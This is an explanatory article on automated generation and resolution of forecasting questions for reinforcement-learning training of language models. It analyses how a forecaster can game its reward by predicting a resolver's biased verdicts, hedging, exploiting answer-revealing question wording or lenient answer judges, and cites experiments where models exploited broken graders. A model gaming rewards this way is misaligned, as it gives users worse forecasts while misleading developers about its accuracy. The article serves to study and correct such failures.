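# Gaming automated question generation and resolution in forecasting training pipelines

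## How automated pipelines write forecasting questions, settle them and reward a model

A language model can put a probability on a future event, such as a court ruling or the choice of a prime minister. Several research groups now train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to make the kind of attempt that scored well. This training needs thousands of questions with known answers, far more than people write, so the groups use software, usually a language model, to turn news or web pages into questions, and other software to settle them.

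The reward in these systems depends on the recorded answer to each question. If that answer is wrong, if the question's wording hints at it, or if the model that grades free-text answers is lenient, a forecaster can get more reward without predicting events any better. Gaming here means raising the reward in ways that don't improve predictions or that make them worse. The forecaster need not plan to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well, including habits that scored well for reasons other than accuracy.

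### The loop

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reduces the forecasting task to the information available strictly before the forecast and a query that fixes the event, the date and the rule for deciding whether the event occurred. An automated pipeline assembles many such pairs of information and query.

An automated pipeline starts from a source text, usually a news article. A question writer, in most pipelines a language model, turns the text into a question about something that was still in the future at a chosen date. The question comes with resolution criteria, which state what counts as Yes, No or the right answer, by what date and according to which source. The forecaster, which is the model being trained, reads the question, often with some news from before the chosen date, and gives a probability, or a short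 answer with a probability attached. A resolver, which can be a model or an ordinary program, decides how the question turned out. If the forecaster answers in words, another model, the answer judge, compares its answer with the one on file. A formula computes a reward from the forecast and the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the forecaster's internal parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely.

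The outcome, Y, is what happened in the world, judged by the question's intended meaning. The verdict, R, is what the pipeline recorded. The two usually agree, but the pipeline uses R, not Y, to compute the reward.

### Why people cannot write the questions, and why waiting is slow

People write forecasting questions for prediction markets such as Polymarket, where traders bet on the answers, and for platforms such as Metaculus, where volunteers answer them for reputation. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons not to rely on these questions for training. There are too few of them. Most are yes/no, so bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time, and training then reinforces it. The questions on each site also lean heavily towards particular topics, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on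 Kalshi.

Question counts from two papers support the first complaint. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screened the Polymarket events that opened and closed within one year for trading activity, difficulty and available news, and kept 1,568. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,000 Polymarket questions for training, then added 100,000 machine-generated ones.

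Time also constrains training, because a question about December gives no reward until December and a training run needs many rounds of reward. Ye and colleagues say that live questions make training impractical because they run on wall-clock time. The usual solution is offline training, which uses questions that have already been settled when the forecaster makes its forecasts. This works because a language model's knowledge stops at some date, so the model still has to predict anything that happened later, provided that no later text gets into its input. In live training, the forecaster predicts events that are still open and receives its reward after the pipeline has settled them.

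The offline method depends on the model's knowledge date, which can be hard to pin down. Chandak and colleagues train Qwen3 models, whose makers don't publish this date. When asked for it, the models most often gave October 2023 or June 2024, although the weights came out in April 2025. Chandak and colleagues accept that some training questions may concern events covered in the model's earlier training data, and they limit their test questions to the months after the release.

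Two papers let a model search for its own evidence during offline training, on questions whose outcomes are already known. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model search an archive of dated news and forecast the same event on several past dates, with the search tool hiding every article published after the forecast date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) go further and give their model web search on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with layers of filters to block pages from after each question's cutoff.

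### Scoring a probability

Rewarding only right answers gives a forecaster no reason to report doubt. When Chandak and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose, but the model's stated probabilities became so inflated that they would have scored better if it had reported zero confidence every time. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives the forecaster its highest expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes for the result being scored. Xu and colleagues name the logarithmic score and the Brier score as the common choices for yes/no events.

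Write p for the forecast probability of Yes, and let R be 1 if the verdict is Yes and 0 if it is No. The log score is

R · ln p + (1 − R) · ln(1 − p),

which is simply the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the verdict that came in. A forecast of 0.8 earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the verdict is Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it is No. The best possible score is 0. There is no worst: a forecast of 0.001 followed by a Yes earns −6.91, and a forecast of exactly 0 followed by a Yes earns minus infinity.

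The Brier score is the squared error, (p − R)². The same forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 after a Yes and 0.64 after a No. Lower is better, so pipelines use the negative of the score as the reward. The score never exceeds 1, so it penalizes confidently wrong forecasts less severely than the log score does.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that the true chance of a Yes verdict is q. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is

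q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. The other term, q(1 − q), reflects how unpredictable the question is. If q is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25. The expected log score is also best when p equals q.

### Learning from the group average

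Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to train the forecaster on its scores. The forecaster attempts the same question several times. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, the attempts contain different reasoning and end in different probabilities. GRPO scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score to get the attempt's advantage. It then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. Suppose four attempts at a yes/no question give 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the verdict is Yes. Their negative Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64, with an average of −0.225, so the advantages are +0.215, +0.135, +0.065 and −0.415. On any single question, GRPO most favours the attempt whose probability is closest to the verdict. It pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities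 only over many questions, some of which resolve the other way.

The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues tried GRPO on Polymarket questions with and without this division. With it, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. However, some answers produced without the division became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team added penalties for that.

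*AlphaBet*, by Ye and colleagues, shows mathematically that subtracting the average reward leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation can change it, because the spread of rewards in a group depends on the verdict. Suppose a group of attempts clusters closely around 0.7. Their Brier scores lie closer together after a Yes than after a No, so the division gives Yes verdicts more weight in the update relative to No verdicts. If the true chance is 0.7, the paper's formula for large groups puts the target of the update at about 0.84, so the algorithm pushes an already accurate forecaster towards overconfidence. This isn't gaming, but it shows that a proper score does not guarantee a proper incentive after the rewards are normalised.

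### OpenForesight: from an article to a reward

Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight, a set of training questions. One sample question, "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July ...", illustrates the whole process.

The source is the *Guardian*'s live blog for that day. The team reserved this newspaper and this month for checking its choices during development, and trained on five other outlets using nearly the same steps. The question writer reads the article along with long instructions, which require it to ask about the future, never mention the article, and choose an answer of one to three words that appears verbatim in the text. For the Ukrainian question, it wrote a line of background about a scheduled vote in parliament. It also wrote resolution criteria, with an official announcement from parliament as the source of truth, 17 July 2025 as the date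 and a full name as the format, and gave the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko.

A different model, the selector, then checks that the article settles the question beyond dispute, that only one answer can be correct and that the question is about the future. If several questions from one article pass, it keeps the best. It also rewrites any background or criteria that reveal the answer. News is often reported after the event, so the pipeline sets the resolution date to the earlier of the writer's proposed date and the article's publication date.

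This process has no resolver. The writer worked backwards from an article that already contained the answer. The criteria name parliament as the authority, but the training recipe relies on the newspaper and never consults parliament. To check the finished training set, Chandak and colleagues gave a larger model each question with its source article, and it reached the recorded answer 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the answers follow from the articles, but the check did not test whether the articles were right.

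At training scale, DeepSeek v3 wrote the questions and Llama 4 Maverick selected them. The source material was 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, three quarters of them from *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*. Drafting three questions per article produced 744,963 questions. The validity check left 295,274, choosing one question per article left 157,260, and removing leaked answers left 150,500. Filtering by answer type, mainly to remove numeric answers, reduced the set to 62,279. Keeping only questions that resolved after the start of 2024 left 52,183, or 7% of the drafts. The training set cost about $2,200, or about four cents per remaining question.

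The forecaster is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In training, its prompt contains the question, the background, the criteria and up to five passages from a fixed news archive. The passages come from articles published at least a month before the resolution date, which for the Ukrainian question excludes anything after mid-June. The prompt also includes the scoring rule and an instruction to maximise the score. The model reasons, then gives a name and a probability. A small judge model, Qwen3-4B, decides whether the name matches the recorded one, allowing for aliases and differences in capitalisation. The reward is a Brier-type score for the stated probability, plus one point if the name matches.

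Suppose the model makes eight attempts, the number used in training. Three say Svyrydenko with probability 0.6, and five name some other politician with probability 0.4. The three correct attempts earn 1.84 each and the five wrong ones −0.16 each. The group average is 0.59, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.25 and each wrong one −0.75. OpenForesight leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the update uses these advantages directly.

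On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, drawn from another five news outlets, the resulting model had a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times larger. The team checked these test questions more thoroughly than it could check the training set. It used a model with web search to discard unanswerable questions and correct the dates, then reviewed the rest by hand.

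### Foresight Learning: writing the question before the answer is known

Working backwards from the answer is convenient, but the question writer then knows the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, called Foresight Learning. Software generates a yes/no question about a later event using only a collection of news frozen at a cutoff date. The forecaster also sees text from before the cutoff.

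A resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, searches news and archives from after the cutoff and decides whether the event occurred. The team discards questions that cannot be settled with high confidence. The resolver is frozen, meaning that training never changes it, and it is never given the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues infer that its mistakes add noise to the reward but create no feedback loop between forecaster and resolver. This separation prevents the forecaster from persuading the resolver, but it does not make the resolver's mistakes random. The resolver may err in the same direction on every question of a certain kind, and the forecaster can tell from a question what kind it is.

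All of this happens before training starts, so the method is fully offline. The collection holds 5,620 questions, a tenth the size of OpenForesight. Of these, 5,120 are for training, with forecast dates from July 2024 to the end of January 2025, and 500 are for testing, with forecast dates from February 2025 on. The forecaster, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, makes four attempts at each question. The software extracts the final number from each attempt, limits it to between 0.001 and 0.999 so that the log score stays finite, and scores only that number. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward but, as in OpenForesight, does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

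Turtel and colleagues state that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. The Qwen3 family has no published cutoff, so this is an assumption, though a reasonable one for most of the period. Their better evidence comes from 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, on which the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 after training. On the pipeline's own test questions, the score fell less, from 0.243 to 0.198. A model that had learned only the quirks of machine-made questions should have improved more on the pipeline's questions than on Metaculus's.

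### FutureWorld: forecasts tonight, rewards tomorrow

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on events that have not happened yet, which the offline groups regard as too slow. They keep the wait manageable by asking only about the next day.

Each day their software collects candidate events from 72 websites. Rules and templates turn these into yes/no questions, such as whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. A language model only filters the questions, removing those it judges unresolvable, trivial or unsafe. Another step balances the topics and cuts the daily total from about 2,000 questions to 500.

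At 20:00 the forecaster receives the batch. It makes four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores each attempt in full, including the search queries and results. At 20:30 the next evening, resolvers written for the individual websites look up the published figures and compare them with the questions, so no language model has to interpret a news story. The system then assigns each stored attempt a negative Brier reward, or −1 if it contained no valid probability, and GRPO updates the model. The update covers the reasoning and the search queries, because the model wrote them, but not the text the search engine returned.

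The pipeline settles questions quickly but has to discard many of them. Over five days of observation, an average of 35.65% had no retrievable answer at the appointed time. At that rate, a day yields about 320 usable questions, and the experiment's eight days of training would have yielded roughly 2,600. The one-day horizon also excludes most of what people want forecasts for, such as wars, laws and elections that are months away.

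Han and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested each day's saved version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration (the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) generally improved from day to day. A separate five-day benchmark with other question formats also showed gains. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that a live loop can run and that a model can learn from it.

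### FutureSearch: a stricter pipeline, built for testing

The company FutureSearch has built the most elaborate question-generation pipeline of the four, although not for training. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, designed it to produce a large, hard test for forecasting systems. It shows how much checking a careful team considers necessary.

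The pipeline began with 2,500 seeds, which are texts that suggest a subject for questions. They were 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. A model with web search proposed between one and seven rough questions per seed. Without search, models invented sources for settling the questions and proposed questions about events that organisers had already postponed. Another model with web search tightened each of the 14,073 drafts and wrote precise resolution criteria.

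Verifier agents with web access then checked each question. One rated its overall quality and another its ambiguity, both on a scale of bad, meh, good and great; only "great" passed. A third judged whether an automated resolver could settle the question, and only the top rating, "very certainly yes", passed. A fourth made a quick forecast to identify trivial questions, but these were so rare that the team left them in. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine.

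The team generated the questions around the start of October 2025, asked for events due by the end of December, and settled them in January 2026. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro investigated each question separately, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 served as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human expert rechecked 100 of the verdicts and found about one in twenty wrong. Those checks took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help, so settling the full set by hand would have taken some 325 hours. A set the size of OpenForesight would take more than 11,000 hours, which is why training pipelines automate the job.

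The table compares the four designs. "Web access" refers to the forecaster's access. Forecasters that have it can search and read with their tools, none of which is built for posting or editing.

| Pipeline | Who writes the questions | Who settles them | Does a judge read the forecaster's words? | Offline or live | Web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight, by Chandak and colleagues | DeepSeek v3, from an article that contains the answer | The source article; no separate resolver | Yes, Qwen3-4B compares the short answer with the recorded one | Offline | None; passages from a fixed news archive |
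| Foresight Learning, by Turtel and colleagues | Automated generator, from news before the cutoff | Gemini 2.5 Flash, frozen, using later sources | No, only the number counts | Offline | None; dated text in the prompt |
| FutureWorld, by Han and colleagues | Rules and templates; a language model filters | A separate program for each source | No, only the number counts | Live, with rewards the next evening | Search |
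| FutureSearch, by Bosse and colleagues | Language models with web search, followed by verifier agents | Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker | No, only the number counts | No training; forecasts on open events | Search and page reading, in a research stage before the forecast |

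## Why the reward favours predicting the verdict over predicting the event

A proper scoring rule guarantees that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probability for whatever result is entered into the formula. In a training pipeline, that result is the verdict, R, which comes from a resolver, a source article or a data feed, all of which contain mistakes. The guarantee applies to forecasts of the outcome, Y, only to the extent that R and Y agree.

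Statisticians know this problem from other settings where the data used to check forecasts contain errors. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats the distinction between the unobserved truth and the faulty data as fundamental to scoring, and warns that comparing forecasts against such data can pick the wrong one as the best.

### The best report

Let x be the forecaster's full input: the question, the criteria and any news. Given x, p is the chance that the event happens, q is the chance of a Yes verdict, and f is the forecast. The resolver's false-positive rate a(x) is the chance of a Yes verdict when the event did not happen, and its false-negative rate b(x) is the chance of a No verdict when it did.

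A Yes verdict can come about in two ways. Either the event happens and the resolver catches it, with probability (1 − b)p, or the event does not happen and the resolver records it anyway, with probability a(1 − p). Adding these gives

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Under both the Brier and the log score, the forecaster does best by reporting q, which is a + (1 − a − b)p. This equals p only when the errors are absent or cancel out.

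*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the same formula for training labels whose probability of flipping varies from case to case. It also gives the inverse, p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b), which requires a + b < 1. When a + b = 1, q equals a for every value of p, so the verdict carries no information about the event.

Suppose a batch of questions asks whether small companies will settle lawsuits by a given date, and half of them do, so p = 0.5. Four out of five settlements never appear in the sources the resolver searches, so it records No for them, and b = 0.8. It never records Yes when there was no settlement, so a = 0. The best report is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

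A forecaster that reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way the question goes. Nine verdicts in ten are No, so a report of 0.1 scores 0.01 on those and 0.81 on the tenth, an average of 0.09 against the verdict. The event itself happens half the time, so the same report averages 0.41 against the outcome. Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore lowers the expected loss that the pipeline computes but raises the expected loss for someone who uses the forecasts. With the log score, the same move improves the expected score against the verdict from −0.69 to −0.33 and worsens it against the outcome from −0.69 to −1.20.

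Both Brier changes are 0.16 because moving from p to q always lowers the expected Brier loss against the verdict by (q − p)² and raises the expected loss against the outcome by the same amount. Since q − p = a(1 − p) − bp, the incentive depends on the difference in frequency between invented events and missed events on questions of that kind. If the two errors are equally common, the honest report also has the lowest expected loss against the verdict.

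Yes/no accuracy does not always reveal the distortion. Menon and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal for each question and below one half, q lies on the same side of 0.5 as p, so the forecaster still picks the likelier answer. When the error rates differ, q and p can fall on opposite sides of 0.5. For example, if 70% of the companies settled, the best report would be 0.14, and a forecaster that had learned to give it would predict No for events that usually happen.

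The same argument applies when the training target is a market price instead of a resolver's verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small models on the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, using the current market price as the target instead of waiting for a result. A model's best report is then the expected price given its inputs. Levy's 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5, but this success carries over to predicting events only as far as the market is right.

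### Random, predictable and forecaster-caused errors

The formula allows a and b to be anything. What a forecaster can do with an error depends on where the error comes from.

An error is unpredictable if nothing in x indicates that it will happen, as when the resolver might misread one page in twenty regardless of the subject. Such errors are different from the chance in the events themselves, which is present even when every verdict is correct. Levy gives the example of a die, where the right forecast for a six is 1/6 but some wrong forecast scores better on any single roll. Levy tested how much this chance matters by turning the answers to arithmetic problems into probabilities and rewarding a model only on a simulated coin flip for each. In one run the model learned nearly as well as with exact answers, and in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its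 answers.

Random resolver errors add to this noise and weaken the signal by the factor 1 − a − b, the slope in the formula above. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders in reinforcement learning, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study it covers, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, though, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

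An error is predictable if the forecaster can infer its likelihood from the question. Errors on unreported lawsuits are predictable because the question names the subject, and the subject determines how often the resolver misses the event. The forecaster can exploit these errors by treating lawsuit questions differently from the rest, even though it has no effect on the verdict.

The predictability of the resolver's errors matters more than their overall rate. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5% for FutureSearch's resolver. If errors at a 5% rate fall at random in both directions, a forecaster can gain only 0.0016 in Brier score by forecasting the verdict instead of the event when the event has a 90% chance, and nothing when the odds are even. If the same number of errors all fall on lawsuit questions, and those make up one-eighth of the set, the resolver is wrong on 40%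 of them. The gain is then 0.16 on each lawsuit question, or 0.02 averaged over the whole set, which is more than twelve times the gain in the 90% case. An audit that reports only the error rate cannot distinguish these situations.

An error caused by the forecaster is one that its own output or actions make more likely, for example when an answer judge accepts vague answers or when a forecaster can edit the page that the resolver will read. The formula for the best report understates the problem in these cases. A forecaster that reports q has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.09 at q = 0.9. If the forecaster can move q, it can lower this loss by making the verdict more certain in either direction, whatever happens in the world. Proper scoring does not prevent this, because its guarantee assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the result. Ye and colleagues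 state in their proof for *AlphaBet* that the forecaster's behaviour must not affect the probabilities of the questions, the evidence or the outcomes.

Random and systematic grading errors can affect training very differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add decimal numbers, using deliberately broken graders. When the grader made random mistakes, training took longer but ended at a similar level. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models started writing code-like text with made-up results. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, one model ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a working grader. This kind of grader reads the model's text, so the experiment is relevant to answer judges but not to resolvers that never see the forecast.

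The evidence is milder for errors tied to the question. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the errors in real test suites for code as persistent and task-specific, unlike the random flips in most experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that such leaky tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. Wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes did more harm, lowering scores on mathematics tests by 1.5 to 9.8 percentage points as their share rose from 10% to 100%. A forecaster may be more exposed than these models were. A model is rewarded for a wrong reference answer in mathematics only if it produces that particular answer, whereas a forecaster only has to raise or lower a probability. This is an inference from the scoring formula, and most of the training experiments in the survey concern mathematics.

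### What a blind resolver prevents

In their paper on Foresight Learning, Turtel and colleagues argue that the design of their pipeline makes resolver errors harmless in one important respect. The argument has three stated premises and needs a fourth:

1. The resolver is a frozen model, so training does not change it.
2. It never sees the forecaster's output or anything about the training.
3. It reads sources from after the forecast date, so its verdict rests on new evidence and is not a second opinion on the text the forecaster saw.
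4. The forecaster cannot change those later sources. The paper takes this for granted, and reasonably: the forecaster has no web access, and the pipeline settled every question before training began.

Turtel and colleagues conclude that the resolver's errors "introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals". An endogenous signal is one that the training loop itself produces, as when a model learns to tailor its answers to the judge that grades them.

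The verdict on a given question is the same whether the forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and the resolver's error rate on that question cannot change as the forecaster does. This rules out endogenous signals, in which the forecaster causes the resolver's errors, and therefore the worst results in the arithmetic experiments.

"Noise" can mean an error that the forecaster did not cause or one that it cannot predict. The premises establish only that the forecaster did not cause the error. The forecaster and the resolver never exchange messages, but they read the same question, so the forecaster can use it to predict some of the resolver's errors if those errors follow a pattern. For example, the resolver may tend to miss events in poorly covered places, or it may hardly ever annul a question, as Bosse and colleagues found with their Gemini 3 Pro agents.

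Two apparent safeguards in the pipeline, freezing the resolver and discarding questions it cannot resolve with high confidence, do little to stop the forecaster from learning to predict the verdict instead of the event. Freezing the resolver keeps its biases constant, which makes them easier to learn. Discarding low-confidence questions leaves in the errors that the resolver makes with high confidence. For example, a resolver that finds no report of a legal settlement may wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that there was none.

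The four premises imply that the noise is harmless only if a and b are the same for all questions, or at least uncorrelated with anything in x. Turtel and colleagues don't claim this, and they acknowledge that automated question writing and resolution may introduce biases or gaps in coverage. There is no evidence that their model relied on such errors, and its improvement on questions that people wrote for Metaculus suggests that most of what it learned was real. But the argument is incomplete without the added assumption, and another pipeline that relied on the same argument could turn out worse.

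### Random errors and clamped forecasts

Even when nobody can predict which verdicts will be wrong, a forecaster can score slightly better by misreporting its probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) derive this for the log score in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that every verdict has the same probability e of being flipped. They then compare a forecaster that reports the true probability with one that clamps it to the range from t to 1 − t, raising lower values to t and reducing higher values to 1 − t.

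The honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 1/2 + e. The clamped one has

1/2 + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t),

which is lowest at t = 2e/(1 + 2e). For e = 0.05 this gives t ≈ 0.09. The loss falls from 0.5500 to 0.5453, so clamping pays, though not by much. The gain comes from the ends of the scale. A forecaster that puts 0.001 on an event loses heavily whenever a false Yes comes in, and at an error rate of 5% that happens often enough to dominate its score.

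Clamping beats honest reporting, but reporting q is best. When error rates are equal in both directions, q = e + (1 − 2e)p, so reporting q moves every forecast towards one half, while clamping changes only the extreme ones. Reporting q has an expected loss of 0.5431 under the same assumptions, so clamping achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over honest reporting. The table shows the three reports for e = 0.05.

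| True probability | Honest report | Clamped report | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.950 |

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noise in the checking data generally favours more spread-out forecasts, and the shift towards the middle is an example of this. Choosing a different proper score for yes/no questions does not help much. According to a theorem in *Composite Binary Losses* (2009), no convex proper loss is robust to random label flips, and both the Brier and the log score are convex.

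Learned hedging of this kind counts as gaming here, because the forecaster's reward rises while its forecasts of events get worse. But the damage is small, and anyone who knows e can undo it with the inverse formula.

### Correcting the score

If the pipeline's operators knew the error rates, they could repair the incentive, for example by converting each forecast into the implied chance of a Yes verdict and scoring that. On a lawsuit question, the pipeline would score a forecast of 0.5 as 0.1. The forecaster then does best by reporting p. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* proves that this works for any proper score.

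Alternatively, the pipeline can leave the forecast alone and change the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct scores whose average over the resolver's errors equals the score against the truth. Write S(f, 1) and S(f, 0) for the ordinary scores of forecast f after a Yes and after a No. A correction of this kind awards

[(1 − a) S(f, 1) − b S(f, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

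after a Yes verdict, and the same expression with the roles of Yes and No exchanged after a No. In the lawsuit example it leaves the score after a No unchanged and awards 5 S(f, 1) − 4 S(f, 0) after a Yes. With the negative Brier score, a forecast of 0.1 then earns −0.01 nine times in ten and −4.01 once in ten. The average is −0.41, exactly what the forecast deserves against the outcome. The price is a much more erratic reward, because the rare Yes verdicts have to make up for all the missed ones.

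Both repairs require a(x) and b(x) for each kind of question, and an average is a poor substitute. Suppose the lawsuits are one question in eight, the resolver is perfect on the rest, and every event has even odds. The average miss rate is 10%. If the pipeline converts all forecasts with that figure, the best report on a lawsuit question rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, while on the other questions, which had no problem, it moves from 0.50 to 0.56. Gupta and Joshi similarly found in practice that one such correction failed on wrong answers that followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true overall error rates.

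### Other reasons for a good or bad score

Several behaviours resemble gaming but have different causes. One is relying on how often questions resolve Yes. The share is 29% in Bosse and colleagues' question set and about 30% on Metaculus, so a forecaster that has learned this will start from roughly 0.3 when it has no other information about a question. This is good forecasting if about 30% of such events happen. It becomes gaming when the recorded rate differs from the real one. In the lawsuit example, a forecaster that always predicts 0.1 is perfectly calibrated to the recorded verdicts but badly calibrated to what actually happened.

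A leaked answer is a different fault. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can tell that the answer must be No, because a Yes could not have been resolved before 2026. The verdict matches the outcome and the forecast is correct, but x no longer contains only what was available on the forecast date. A search tool that returns pages published after that date breaks the same condition. Leaks and gaming overlap when the way the pipeline writes its questions hints at the answer, because a model can then learn to use the hint, which earns reward in training but is useless for forecasting events that have not happened yet.

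Contests also give forecasters an incentive to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin that decides whether a long series of visible coins lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for every visible coin and scores −0.69 per flip on the log score. A gambler who always says 2/3 scores −0.64 if the visible coins favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails, or about −0.75 on average. The gambler's average is worse, but the gambler has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster, who never comes first if someone else bets on tails. A winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to using a similar strategy.

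GRPO doesn't create such a contest, even though it compares attempts at the same question, because it rewards an attempt's margin over the group's average, not its rank. Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the expected update, so an attempt that gambles loses on average, as it would without the comparison. The contest incentive arises later, if developers train many models and keep the one that scores highest on a benchmark.

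The overconfidence caused by GRPO's optional division by the standard deviation is a separate fault, because it lowers the forecaster's reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that models trained on the same kind of reward with either of two other algorithms, PPO or RLOO, were well calibrated.

### Why no intention is needed

Suppose the forecaster makes two attempts at a lawsuit question and, by chance, one gives 0.5 and the other 0.1. After a No verdict, their negative Brier rewards are −0.25 and −0.01, so the lower forecast gets an advantage of +0.12. After a Yes, it gets −0.28. Since nine verdicts in ten are No, the lower forecast's average advantage is +0.08. Over many such questions, training makes the reasoning that leads to low forecasts more common. This happens even if the model has no information that there is a resolver or that the resolver misses settlements.

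The arithmetic experiments show the same thing in a cruder form. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that rejected correct answers in English, and Gupta and Joshi report that the models learned to answer in Chinese without being told about the rule. Paleka and colleagues similarly argue that attempts to raise scores on forecasting benchmarks may unintentionally lead models to exploit shortcuts.

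The forecaster cannot separate the event from the verdict, because training provides only verdicts. A 10% rate of Yes verdicts could mean that one company in ten settled and the resolver made no errors, or that half settled and the resolver missed 80% of the settlements. More training questions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. That requires independent evidence about the outcomes, such as court records that the resolver did not search. Without such evidence, the forecaster may write in its reasoning that small companies rarely settle, and the verdicts in its training will have supported that belief.

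## Patterns in machine-written questions that give away the answer

The errors discussed so far arise when the pipeline resolves its questions, but it can also introduce faults when it writes them. Even if every question is resolved correctly, a forecaster can learn to rely on clues to the answer in a question's wording, or in the fact that the pipeline asked it at all.

### Questions written from the news

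Daily Oracle is a forecasting benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news. One of its questions, set in early November 2024, is whether a body will be found "inside a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street" in Detroit. A reader can work out that the answer is Yes without any news from Detroit, because nobody would have asked unless somebody had already found the body. Another question is whether a recall of apple juice will expand to 133,500 cases. Paleka and colleagues, who picked out the trash can example, estimate that more than 90% of the benchmark's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgement subjective.

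These patterns arise because journalists mostly report things that happened. For example, they report schools closing in Nevada but not schools staying open in Washington. A model that writes questions from articles therefore sees mostly events that occurred, and it copies details that were available only because the event happened.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let w₁ be the chance that the pipeline produces a particular question if the event happens, and w₀ the chance that it produces the same question if the event does not happen. Then

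odds of Yes among the pipeline's questions = odds of Yes in the world × w₁/w₀.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of such a discovery on a given block in a given fortnight is 1 in 100,000, and the pipeline is a million times more likely to write the question after a discovery than without one. The odds among its questions are ten to one in favour of Yes, a probability of 0.91. A forecaster that learns to predict 0.91 is calibrated on the training set, but it overstates the risk on an ordinary block by a factor of about 90,000.

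The same ratio can keep an outcome out of the generated questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But journalists write little about a company that no longer exists, so a pipeline working from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that question. A forecaster trained on the pipeline's output therefore learns mainly from questions about companies that survived.

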